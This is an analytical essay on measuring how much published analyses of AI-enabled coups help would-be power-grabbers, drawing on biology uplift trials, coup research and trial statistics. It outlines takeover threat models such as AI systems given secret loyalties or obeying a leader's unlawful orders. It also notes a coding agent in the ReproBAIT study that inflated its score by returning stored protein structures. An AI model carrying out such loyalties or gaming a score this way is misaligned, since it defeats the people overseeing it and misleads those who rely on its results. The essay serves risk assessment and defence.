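# Why the uplift from publications on AI-enabled power grabs is hard to measure

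## What would have to be measured

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state, or a comparable institution, by a small group. An AI-enabled coup is a power grab in which advanced AI does work that once needed the cooperation of many people. Past coups needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and a workforce to keep the economy going, and these people could refuse. The concern is that AI might one day let a leader manage without them.

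In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this concern and name three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone who controls the development of AI could give the systems a secret loyalty that testers would struggle to find. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would give them an unmatched advantage in strategy, weapons development and hacking. The authors think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. All three factors presuppose AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025.

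Governance analysis of this kind examines how institutions could fail or come under the control of a few people, usually in order to propose safeguards. Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It is hard to argue for such measures without describing the threats they guard against, and anyone can read those descriptions.

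### The worry about publishing

In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar herself lists ways in which efforts to prevent it could backfire. Publicising how a small group could gain control might give ideas to people who want it. It might also start a scramble, since some people may try to seize power first if everyone thinks that everyone else is trying to consolidate it. Those who stand to gain may also organise against the safeguards. She therefore recommends work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse. She considers transparency measures and alignment audits, which check whether an AI system pursues aims other than the stated ones, safer than detailed threat modelling, which involves working out who might attack and how.

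In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she added that public writing should be fairly abstract, and that authors should ask how much the actor they are writing about already knows. As a non-technical person, she doubts she would spot a clever technical route that the head of an AI lab had missed. She might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI had missed, and she would be more careful with that. She first drafted her profile as one about AI-enabled coups, but changed the subject, partly because other routes to concentrated power had come to matter more to her and partly because "coups" seemed likely to draw people into a political fight. So the worry, whether or not it is well founded, has already changed what at least one researcher publishes.

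The case for publishing is based on what defenders need. The safeguards that Forethought proposes require action from developers, legislatures, procurement officials and armed forces, and Forethought argues that they must act before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. It also hopes for a broad consensus under which powerful actors would keep each other in check, formed while nobody yet knows who will have the upper hand. It is difficult to see how such a consensus could form in private.

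Davidson argued more specifically, in the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that working through a threat in detail can reveal countermeasures. His example was a scheme in which AI companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place, so that investigators could test them for secret loyalties years later with better tools. He, too, prefers milder language for many audiences ("system integrity", "checks and balances"), though he thinks explicit talk of coups helps people think clearly.

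Davidson and Hadshar both want some public discussion of AI-enabled power grabs, but not a handbook for carrying them out. It remains unclear how much detail defenders need and whether the same detail would help an attacker. If threat modelling finds countermeasures by finding weak points, the benefit and danger of a publication will tend to rise together.

### Information hazard and uplift

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The familiar case is specific data, such as a blueprint for a bomb, but governance analysis fits two of Bostrom's other categories better. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a suitably prepared reader can develop without a detailed specification. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public.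 Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who singles out the most potent has done part of the search for the adversary. The better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to the other side. Suppression can also backfire, since an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

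He catalogued these harms but deliberately left aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. He expressed only a hope about research into risks, writing that "one likes to believe" it reduces, on balance, the risks it studies. To test that hope for a particular publication, someone would have to quantify both how much it increases those risks and how much it reduces them.

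On the attackers' side, the quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much a given tool or text increases someone's chance of achieving an aim, compared with what that chance would have been if the tool or text had not been available. A reader who would have worked out the same plan alone, at the same time, gets no uplift from finding it in print.

In AI safety, "uplift" normally refers to the effect of access to an AI model, but here it refers to the effect of access to a text. People disagree even about the usual sense, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, focuses on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological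 and nuclear risks but lacks a methodological definition, and OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one version of a model to the next. The same paper notes that the word is biased because it implies improvement, while a "treatment effect" can be positive, zero or negative. A published text can help both attackers and defenders, so the overall result needs a neutral term, "net effect", which means the change in the chance of a successful power grab after counting the help to both.

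### The arithmetic

Suppose that an actor attempts a power grab in a given year with probability a, and that an attempt succeeds with probability s. The yearly risk from that actor is a × s. A publication can move either number, because it may lead someone to try who would not have tried, and it may make an attempt more likely to work. Call the changes Δa and Δs. The new risk is (a + Δa) × (s + Δs), and subtracting the old risk leaves:

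change in risk = s×Δa + a×Δs + Δa×Δs

The term s×Δa is the risk from extra attempts at the old success rate. a×Δs is the risk that the higher success rate adds to attempts that would have happened anyway, and Δa×Δs is the risk it adds to the extra attempts.

The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the formula behaves.

| | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly risk |
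|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| After publication, if only attackers make use of it | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.000625 |
| After publication, if defenders make use of it too | 0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.00031 |

If the risk of a successful power grab starts at 0.0004 a year, or about one in 2,500 years, and publication raises both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success by a quarter, the risk rises by 56 per cent because the two chances multiply. More attempts add 0.0001, better odds add another 0.0001, and the combination adds 0.000025. If legislators and developers also act on the publication and halve the new success rate from 0.25 to 0.125, the risk falls to about 0.00031. This is lower than before publication, even though attempts are still more frequent.

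With these figures the break-even point is a success rate of 0.16, so defenders have to cut the new rate by 36 per cent. Publication has done slight harm if they cut it by a third, and slight good if they cut it by two-fifths. Someone who had measured the attackers' gain perfectly, but knew only that defenders had cut the rate by between a third and two-fifths, could not tell which. Working out whether the net effect is harmful or good therefore requires estimates for both sides.

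The dangers in the 80,000 Hours profile affect different parts of the formula. New ideas could raise s, and perhaps a as well. A scramble for power raises a, and could do so even if nobody learns anything about how to seize a state. Organised opposition to safeguards raises s by weakening the defence. Defenders can lower both s and a. Forethought suggests that leaders might only contemplate seizing power when they see a clear opportunity, in which case good safeguards would prevent some attempts as well as defeat others.

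All this applies to one actor, but the total risk is the sum over every actor who might try to seize power. Some safeguards move risk from one actor to another, which makes the defenders' gains hard to count. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of audits for secret loyalties, which make a coup by a company harder but may also weaken companies as a check on a government that abuses its power. Government oversight of laboratories raises the opposite problem. A study that followed only company leaders might show a fall in risk when the total had stayed the same or risen.

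An estimate of the level of risk is also different from an estimate of a publication's effect on it. Asked on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent, called the figure "very made up", and wondered whether it should be higher, since a coup could come from a company or from the executive. Even if the figure were exactly right, it would be the risk in a world where his report exists. The report's effect is the difference between that risk and the risk in a world without the report.

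### What tips the balance between attack and defence

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a general framework for this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They wrote about publishing AI research, but the factors they identify apply to governance analysis with little adjustment.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or found it elsewhere, and on whether they can understand and apply it. Publication therefore helps moderately capable attackers most, because they can act on an idea they would not otherwise have had.

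The people who worry Forethought most may well fall into the latter group. One of its three risk factors is exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in strategic planning and other areas. A person with such a system could presumably ask it for a plan and would have little use for a think-tank report. If so, the uplift is larger for actors with weaker AI, or in the years before such systems exist. But Bostrom's attention hazard complicates this, because a leader who could get a plan on request may never think to ask for one. Knowing how to do something mainly affects s, while being reminded that it is possible mainly affects a. Proof that attackers already knew everything in a publication would therefore reduce a×Δs to almost nothing, but might not reduce s×Δa at all.

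On the defenders' side, the questions are whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to find and spread. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can write a patch and distribute it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, partly because social systems are harder to patch than software. Changing constitutions, military chains of command or procurement rules takes legislation or negotiation, and the person who can block a change may be the one it would restrain. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, although some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, would not be under one person's control.

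This makes the halved success rate in the example look optimistic, at least in the short run. Defenders do have time in their favour. Forethought published its analysis before the AI it describes existed, so attackers could not act on most of it immediately, while developers and governments could begin to prepare. The same text may therefore be harmful on balance over one period and beneficial over another, so researchers have to specify which years a measurement covers.

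### What a trial can detect

The standard way to measure uplift to attackers is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to receive something or not and compares the groups. If people could choose for themselves, the readers of a document might do better simply because the keenest had chosen to read it. With chance assignment and enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything except the thing being tested. The results of the control group, which does not receive it, can therefore stand in for how the other group would have done without it, which nobody can observe in a single person.

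In another invented case, researchers give a document to 100 people, withhold it from another 100, and set them all a difficult task. Twenty-five of the readers and twenty of the control group succeed. The gap is five percentage points, but another 200 people would have produced a somewhat different gap. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of many repeated studies, usually 95 per cent. Here the interval runs from about minus 7 points to plus 17, so the document may have hindered people, made no difference, or nearly doubled their rate of success.

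Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the document raises success from 20 to 25 per cent, a trial of this size has only about one chance in seven of detecting it by the usual standard, which allows a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. Reaching the common target of 80 per cent power would take roughly 1,100 people in each group. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend a stricter standard for novel claims, one false alarm in 200, which would raise the number to about 1,850. A finding of no significant difference in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the document is harmless.

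The guidelines also caution that a result holds for the population, task and setting of the study, and that extending it to others takes further evidence. Deciding what counts as success is a related difficulty. Researchers often have to settle for a proxy outcome, an observable result that stands in for one they cannot observe. Those who study biological risk have run trials with proxy outcomes, testing access to an AI model rather than to a document.

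## Controlled trials of uplift in biology

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest of these trials there in the summer of 2025. The group tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help people with almost no laboratory experience do the practical work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks, 153 novices carried out harmless versions of that work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

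### The Active Site trial

Active Site randomly assigned 76 of the novices to a control group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that companies normally use to block dangerous requests. Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices. Before assigning the groups, it gave everyone four hours of training in using a model so that both groups would start with similar skills.

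Participants were given five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff stated a goal for each task but taught no biology. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt a task as often as time allowed.

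The participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment or analysis collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over. Active Site registered its main outcome before the participants began, and its analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which group. This left little room to search for the most striking comparison afterwards.

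Five of the 76 people in the control group completed the core tasks (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2 per cent). The risk ratio, the rate with models divided by the rate without, is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, and with models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

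The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8 per cent managed with models and 55.3 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was wider (79.7 per cent against 62.5) and statistically significant. However, this was one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number they made.

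Because so few people finished, the team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. In this model, the success rate on a typical task is about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold, is 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5 per cent. The team devised this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered.

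The most consistent sign that models helped came from intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, and for each task the probability that models helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent. Results for different steps are correlated, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. Still, someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, and a real attacker would have no fixed deadline.

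A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of working on one product from start to finish.

### How many people a clear answer takes

Active Site had planned for a much larger effect. From pilot simulations, it assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, it would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be far harder than it had assumed, and harder than the outside forecasters it consulted had expected. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent.

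Suppose that models raise the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, which would double the risk if the number of attempts stayed the same. The number of people needed in each group to detect this rise is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The usual limit of one false alarm in 20 sets z₁ at 1.96, and a power of 80 per cent sets z₂ at 0.84, so the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84. The terms in square brackets measure how much each group's result would vary by chance, and they come to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. The gap between the rates is 0.05, or 0.0025 when squared. The trial therefore needs 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430, people per group.

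Active Site had 76 and 77 people in its two groups. Its one-sided test, which could detect only an improvement, lowers the requirement to about 340 per group, still more than four times what it had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for novel claims, which would raise the requirement to about 730 per group. Smaller effects require much larger groups because the formula for group size divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent at the ordinary standard would take nearly 1,500 people in each group.

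The trial cost $1.9 million and a team of four worked on it for more than a year, according to one of its organisers in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That is about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 430 people in each group would cost about $10.7 million at the same rate. The actual cost would probably be lower, since most of the costs were fixed. The organiser considers skilled staff scarcer than money, and points out that leading sets of biology test questions for AI models have cost comparable amounts, from an estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

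### A large effect on screen

In the same month as the Active Site results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large and statistically clear effect. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory practice, others were programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds outside science, alternated between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without.

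Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them, a factor of roughly three and a half. The study's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two conditions. Novices with models also beat experts working without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

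The effect was large and each of the ten people answered many questions, so it was detectable with far fewer people than Active Site recruited. But most of the question-and-answer results come from those ten, who may not resemble novices in general.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is at the other extreme. It gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task of making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. Within two attempts, three people in the internet-only group and four in the ChatGPT group finished the procedure, though a chemical test confirmed the protein for only two and three of them, respectively. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same seven people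 would have finished either way, random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the ChatGPT group half the time.

The Los Alamos team argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They therefore do not regard the small numbers as a defect that a bigger budget should fix. They would rather record what people do at each stage, including their mistakes. In early sessions, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this show where a model helps or misleads, and where a safeguard might work.

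This is a good argument for watching participants closely, but a weaker one against measuring uplift. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it raises the success rate by a tenth or triples it, and a detailed description of ten people isn't enough to determine that. Active Site's step-by-step record suggests that a trial can combine close observation with measurement, since how far each of the 153 participants got is more informative than which nine finished.

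The pilot also showed that it is hard to choose a suitable task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, since a task that most people can do unaided leaves no room for uplift to appear. Active Site's core sequence met this condition, but hardly anyone in the model group could complete it either, so the trial provided little information about the difference between the groups.

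### Why the answers differ

Participants in both of the larger studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so the choice of models does not explain the gap between the results. The studies differed most in the outcome they measured. On a computer-based problem, the model's answer may be what the researchers score, so a novice can do well by copying it. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In a laboratory, the novice still has to turn the answer into living cells or correctly assembled DNA.

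The Active Site participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. The model group's belief that the models were useful fell between the second week and the eighth. People who used the models more heavily were not detectably better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the group never uploaded an image to a model. So the trial measured how much help novices got from the models, which may be much less than the models could have given.

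A written plan is a third kind of proxy outcome, between a test question and a finished experiment. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had experts blindly grade attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model. They confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. An earlier RAND exercise on biological attacks had found no significant difference. The 2026 study also separates help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. The same distinction would be useful for a publication, whose readers may include people with no plan and people who want to fix one. Nobody carries out the plans, so the grades are only expert opinions about what would work.

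In the longest task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups received the key scientific paper on the subject, and the advantage from using models disappeared. The average score was 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that, with the paper in hand, participants only had to read the right literature rather than find it. If so, a single well-chosen text can provide much of the help people would otherwise seek from a model. This is only weak evidence, because about 15 people did the task, the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions, and some models refused to help. Everyone also had the paper, so we can't tell how people would have done without it.

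These results provide little evidence about skilled attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help moderately capable people most, and novices may be too unskilled to succeed even with the help of a text or model. According to the METR post, trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure.

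### How quickly a result dates

Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By the organiser's count, four new frontier models appeared during the eight-week trial. Participants got access to two of them as they came out, so the models being tested changed during the trial.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) focused on a step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a list and a suitable method for joining them. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce the right DNA, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the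 main obstacle.

The participants' laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left only 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. Their success rate was 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the original 56. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

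The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better, and conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. Better advice may not lead to more finished experiments, and only another trial could show that it does. But the finding of "no significant uplift" applied to particular models, and some of their faults had been fixed in newer models within about a year. The organiser who wrote for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model.

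A measurement of a publication's uplift would go out of date in the same way, even though the text doesn't change. Better models let readers do more without the publication, which would lower its uplift. They might also raise it by helping readers apply a text that was previously too difficult for them.

### The nearest thing to a trial of a publication

None of these studies gave a document to some people and withheld it from others. The closest study to such a trial used AI systems in place of human readers. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. The team came from SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

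AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers publish only part of how a tool works, either to protect its commercial value or to keep it from people who might misuse it. Holding back the code achieves little if an agent can reconstruct the tool from the paper.

The study covered three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein structures. The third is a closed-source program for designing molecules, which the researchers do not name. In each attempt to rebuild a tool, an agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, training data and no internet connection. In half of the attempts, the agent received only the abstract of the paper about the tool, and in the other half it received the full text. A separate system scored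 one selected function of the rebuilt tool, using test data or requests that the agent had not seen, and expressed the result as a percentage of the original tool's score. Four agents made three attempts at each tool with each amount of information, for a total of 72.

| Tool | Mean score with the abstract only | Mean score with the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| Unnamed molecular design tool | 100.9% | 99.8% |
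| RFdiffusion3 (three of the four agents) | 7.2% | 13.7% |

The full paper visibly improved scores only for ProteinMPNN, by 7.7 points on average, and every agent's mean score rose. The scores of the individual attempts imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 14 points. For the molecular design tool, the agents matched the original with the abstract alone, so the full paper had nothing to add. For RFdiffusion3, the scores varied too much to be informative. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 57.9, 1.1 and 0 per cent in three attempts with the same abstract. The original developers' training code scored zero under the same limits, so 12 hours may have been too short.

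Even these results have problems with the control condition. An agent that receives only the abstract may have seen the full paper or the tool's code in training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of such recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only seven of the 48 attempts at the other two tools. If the agents already knew some of what was in the paper, the 7.7 points understate how much it would help a reader who did not. The study also had no condition in which the agent received no text. Because even the abstract reveals that the tool exists and what it does, the study can measure what the details add but not the effect of drawing attention to an idea.

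With those reservations, this experiment tests what a publication adds, and it is cheap to run. An attempt cost between $12.73 and $31.24 on average, depending on the tool, or about $1,500 for all 72, excluding staff time and scoring. Researchers can also start the same agent afresh in each condition, which they can't do with a person who has already read the paper. Failed attempts harm nobody, so researchers can run as many as they can afford.

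All of this depends on an end product that a computer can check. The test uses natural proteins whose sequences are on record, so a program can count how much of each sequence the rebuilt version of ProteinMPNN recovers. The score is available as soon as the attempt ends, means the same thing in both conditions, and does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether the agent has understood the paper.

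Even when a product can be checked, researchers can misread its score. GPT-5.6 Sol, missing from the last row of the table, scored about 100 per cent on RFdiffusion3 by storing and returning known protein structures instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. The two best attempts by Claude Opus 5 scored close to 60 per cent, but almost none of their structures contained a beta sheet, a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 samples. Muthupandiyan and colleagues could detect both shortcuts because they had the original tool and a large archive of real proteins for comparison.

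## Why the same trial cannot be run on a power-grab analysis

The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggest a template for stating what a trial found, which covers the people and the task, what the researchers gave them, how much the outcome changed, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. Researchers could arrange almost none of the trial needed to fill in this template for an analysis of AI-enabled coups. The finding would be roughly that, among heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, receiving the analysis raised the chance of a successful power grab by some number of percentage points over ten years, compared with not receiving it.

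More money, time or participants would remove some of the obstacles. Others would remain whatever the budget, or could be removed only by changing the question. Biology trials face milder versions of several of these obstacles. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running trials of AI assistance, and heard about participants who don't resemble attackers, unrealistic tasks and control groups that cheat. The researchers describe nine problems and consider only one, models that change during a study, to be peculiar to this kind of AI. The others have precedents in ordinary trials.

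### Who would take part

Researchers cannot enrol heads of state, generals or the leaders of AI projects and randomly assign some of them to read a publication. Paskov and colleagues distinguish between populations that are expensive to recruit and populations that nobody can recruit. One of their interviewees studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A larger grant would have solved that problem, but it would not let researchers recruit a sample of people who might seize a state.

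Even if they all volunteered, there would be too few of them. In the invented example from the first section, one actor's yearly risk was 0.0004. If a publication doubled that risk, detecting the change would take about 59,000 person-years in each group, by the formula used for the biology trials. With one leader from each of the world's roughly 200 countries, split into two groups of 100, the trial would last nearly six centuries.

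Critics often say the biology trials also study the wrong people. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they are likely to benefit before novices do, and these more dangerous users may have had uplift for years by the time a trial finds it in novices.

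The usual defence of novice trials is that novices far outnumber experts. If one American in a million would kill on a vast scale given the means, about 300 Americans would do so, but the expected number among the 200,000 or so with doctorates in biology is 0.2. Novices could then account for much of the risk even if each is much less likely to succeed than an expert.

This defence fails for power grabs because someone who commands no troops, runs no ministry and controls no advanced AI adds almost nothing to the risk, however many such people there are. A trial that gave students a governance analysis would therefore have little bearing on the danger. The guidelines treat this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. Their example is AI assistance that helps novices a great deal and experts not at all.

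Biologists can pay experts to take part in a trial. OpenAI's 2024 trial, which Gupta and colleagues include in their comparison of uplift studies, had 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. A hired virologist has the same skills as a hostile one and lacks only the intent. A retired general may know as much as a serving one but no longer has the command, which is most of what makes an attempted power grab possible. Retired generals and former ministers could still tell researchers how much of a text was new to them, so cost is the obstacle to measuring what experienced people would learn. But even with unlimited funding, a trial with these participants could not show what people in power would do with that knowledge.

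### What would count as success

Active Site could use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one because the laboratory work is similar. It is much harder to find a harmless equivalent of gaining the obedience of an army or a civil service.

*Seizing Power* (2014), by Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, is a study of why military coups succeed or fail. Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who expects the coup to succeed has a reason to support it, and if enough officers expect it to succeed, it does. Singh rejects the views that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

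Singh tested the battle and election theories on a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, and closely studied seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters were much stronger than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they came to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

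Orbach, a historian, accepts Singh's theory in outline but thinks it leaves too much out. Seven of the eight close studies come from one country, and the database starts too late to include the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. Singh also gives little weight to ideology and civilians, though both have helped to defeat coups. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in 1936, the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and even the officers' sympathisers could not defy a ruler they regarded as divine. In Turkey in 2016, angry crowds and all the main opposition parties helped to defeat the plotters.

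A trial would be impossible on either account. If Singh is right, the outcome depends on what many people believe about one another at a moment of real danger. In an exercise, everyone knows that nobody will go to prison for backing the loser, so the fear that drives the real decision is missing. If Orbach is right, the exercise would also have to reproduce the participants' loyalties and the public's reaction. The exercise would therefore lack construct validity, meaning that it would not measure what the researchers want to know. Even a flawless experiment gives, in the words of the guidelines, "a credible answer to the wrong question" if it measures the wrong outcome.

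Some power grabs have no clear outcome even in real life. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on the office one by one, often legally. Davidson gave Venezuela as the fullest example on AXRP, and noted that it is hard to say exactly when such a coup has taken place. To count successes, researchers would have to decide when a coup counts as complete, and might have to follow a country for decades.

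Researchers could break the problem into smaller tasks with observable results, as biologists do. But one practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal does not rule out uplift on routes the study left out. This limitation is serious in biology and worse for power grabs, because Forethought describes several routes that need quite different resources.

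The theory of AI-enabled coups offers the best reason to expect the obstacle to shrink. Davidson recalled on AXRP that a military government in Ghana had to hand back power after people turned against it, because the country could not function without their cooperation. Sufficiently capable AI might replace those people. A coup's success would then depend less on what people believe and more on whether AI systems follow orders, which researchers can test in a simulation. Defenders already have reason to do some of that testing, since they need to know whether a model would refuse an unlawful order. But the tests would measure what the AI can do rather than what a reader gains from a text, and the people AI had not replaced would still have to decide whether to resist.

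### Who would go without the text

A trial also needs people who do not receive the thing being tested. This is already a problem in studies of AI, because a control group with internet access can easily use a chatbot in secret. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, where patients who do not get the drug probably have no way of acquiring it. Researchers respond by lending out restricted laptops, blocking websites, or offering an amnesty at the end so that participants who cheated can admit it and have their data excluded.

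None of this would work with a public report and a head of state. Someone who has never opened the report may have heard its argument from an adviser, the news, or an AI system that found it online and summarized it. The guidelines call this contamination and list it as a threat to internal validity, which is whether the difference between the groups comes from the thing being tested. If half of the control group has learned the main idea, a trial will understate the effect of reading the report, perhaps severely.

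Researchers could avoid this problem by running the trial before publication, with a draft that nobody outside the team has seen. They would give the draft to a random half of their participants and something else to the rest. If the rest read nothing, the trial would count material already in earlier books on coups as uplift from the draft. Such a trial would be affordable and would measure what one person learns from reading alone.

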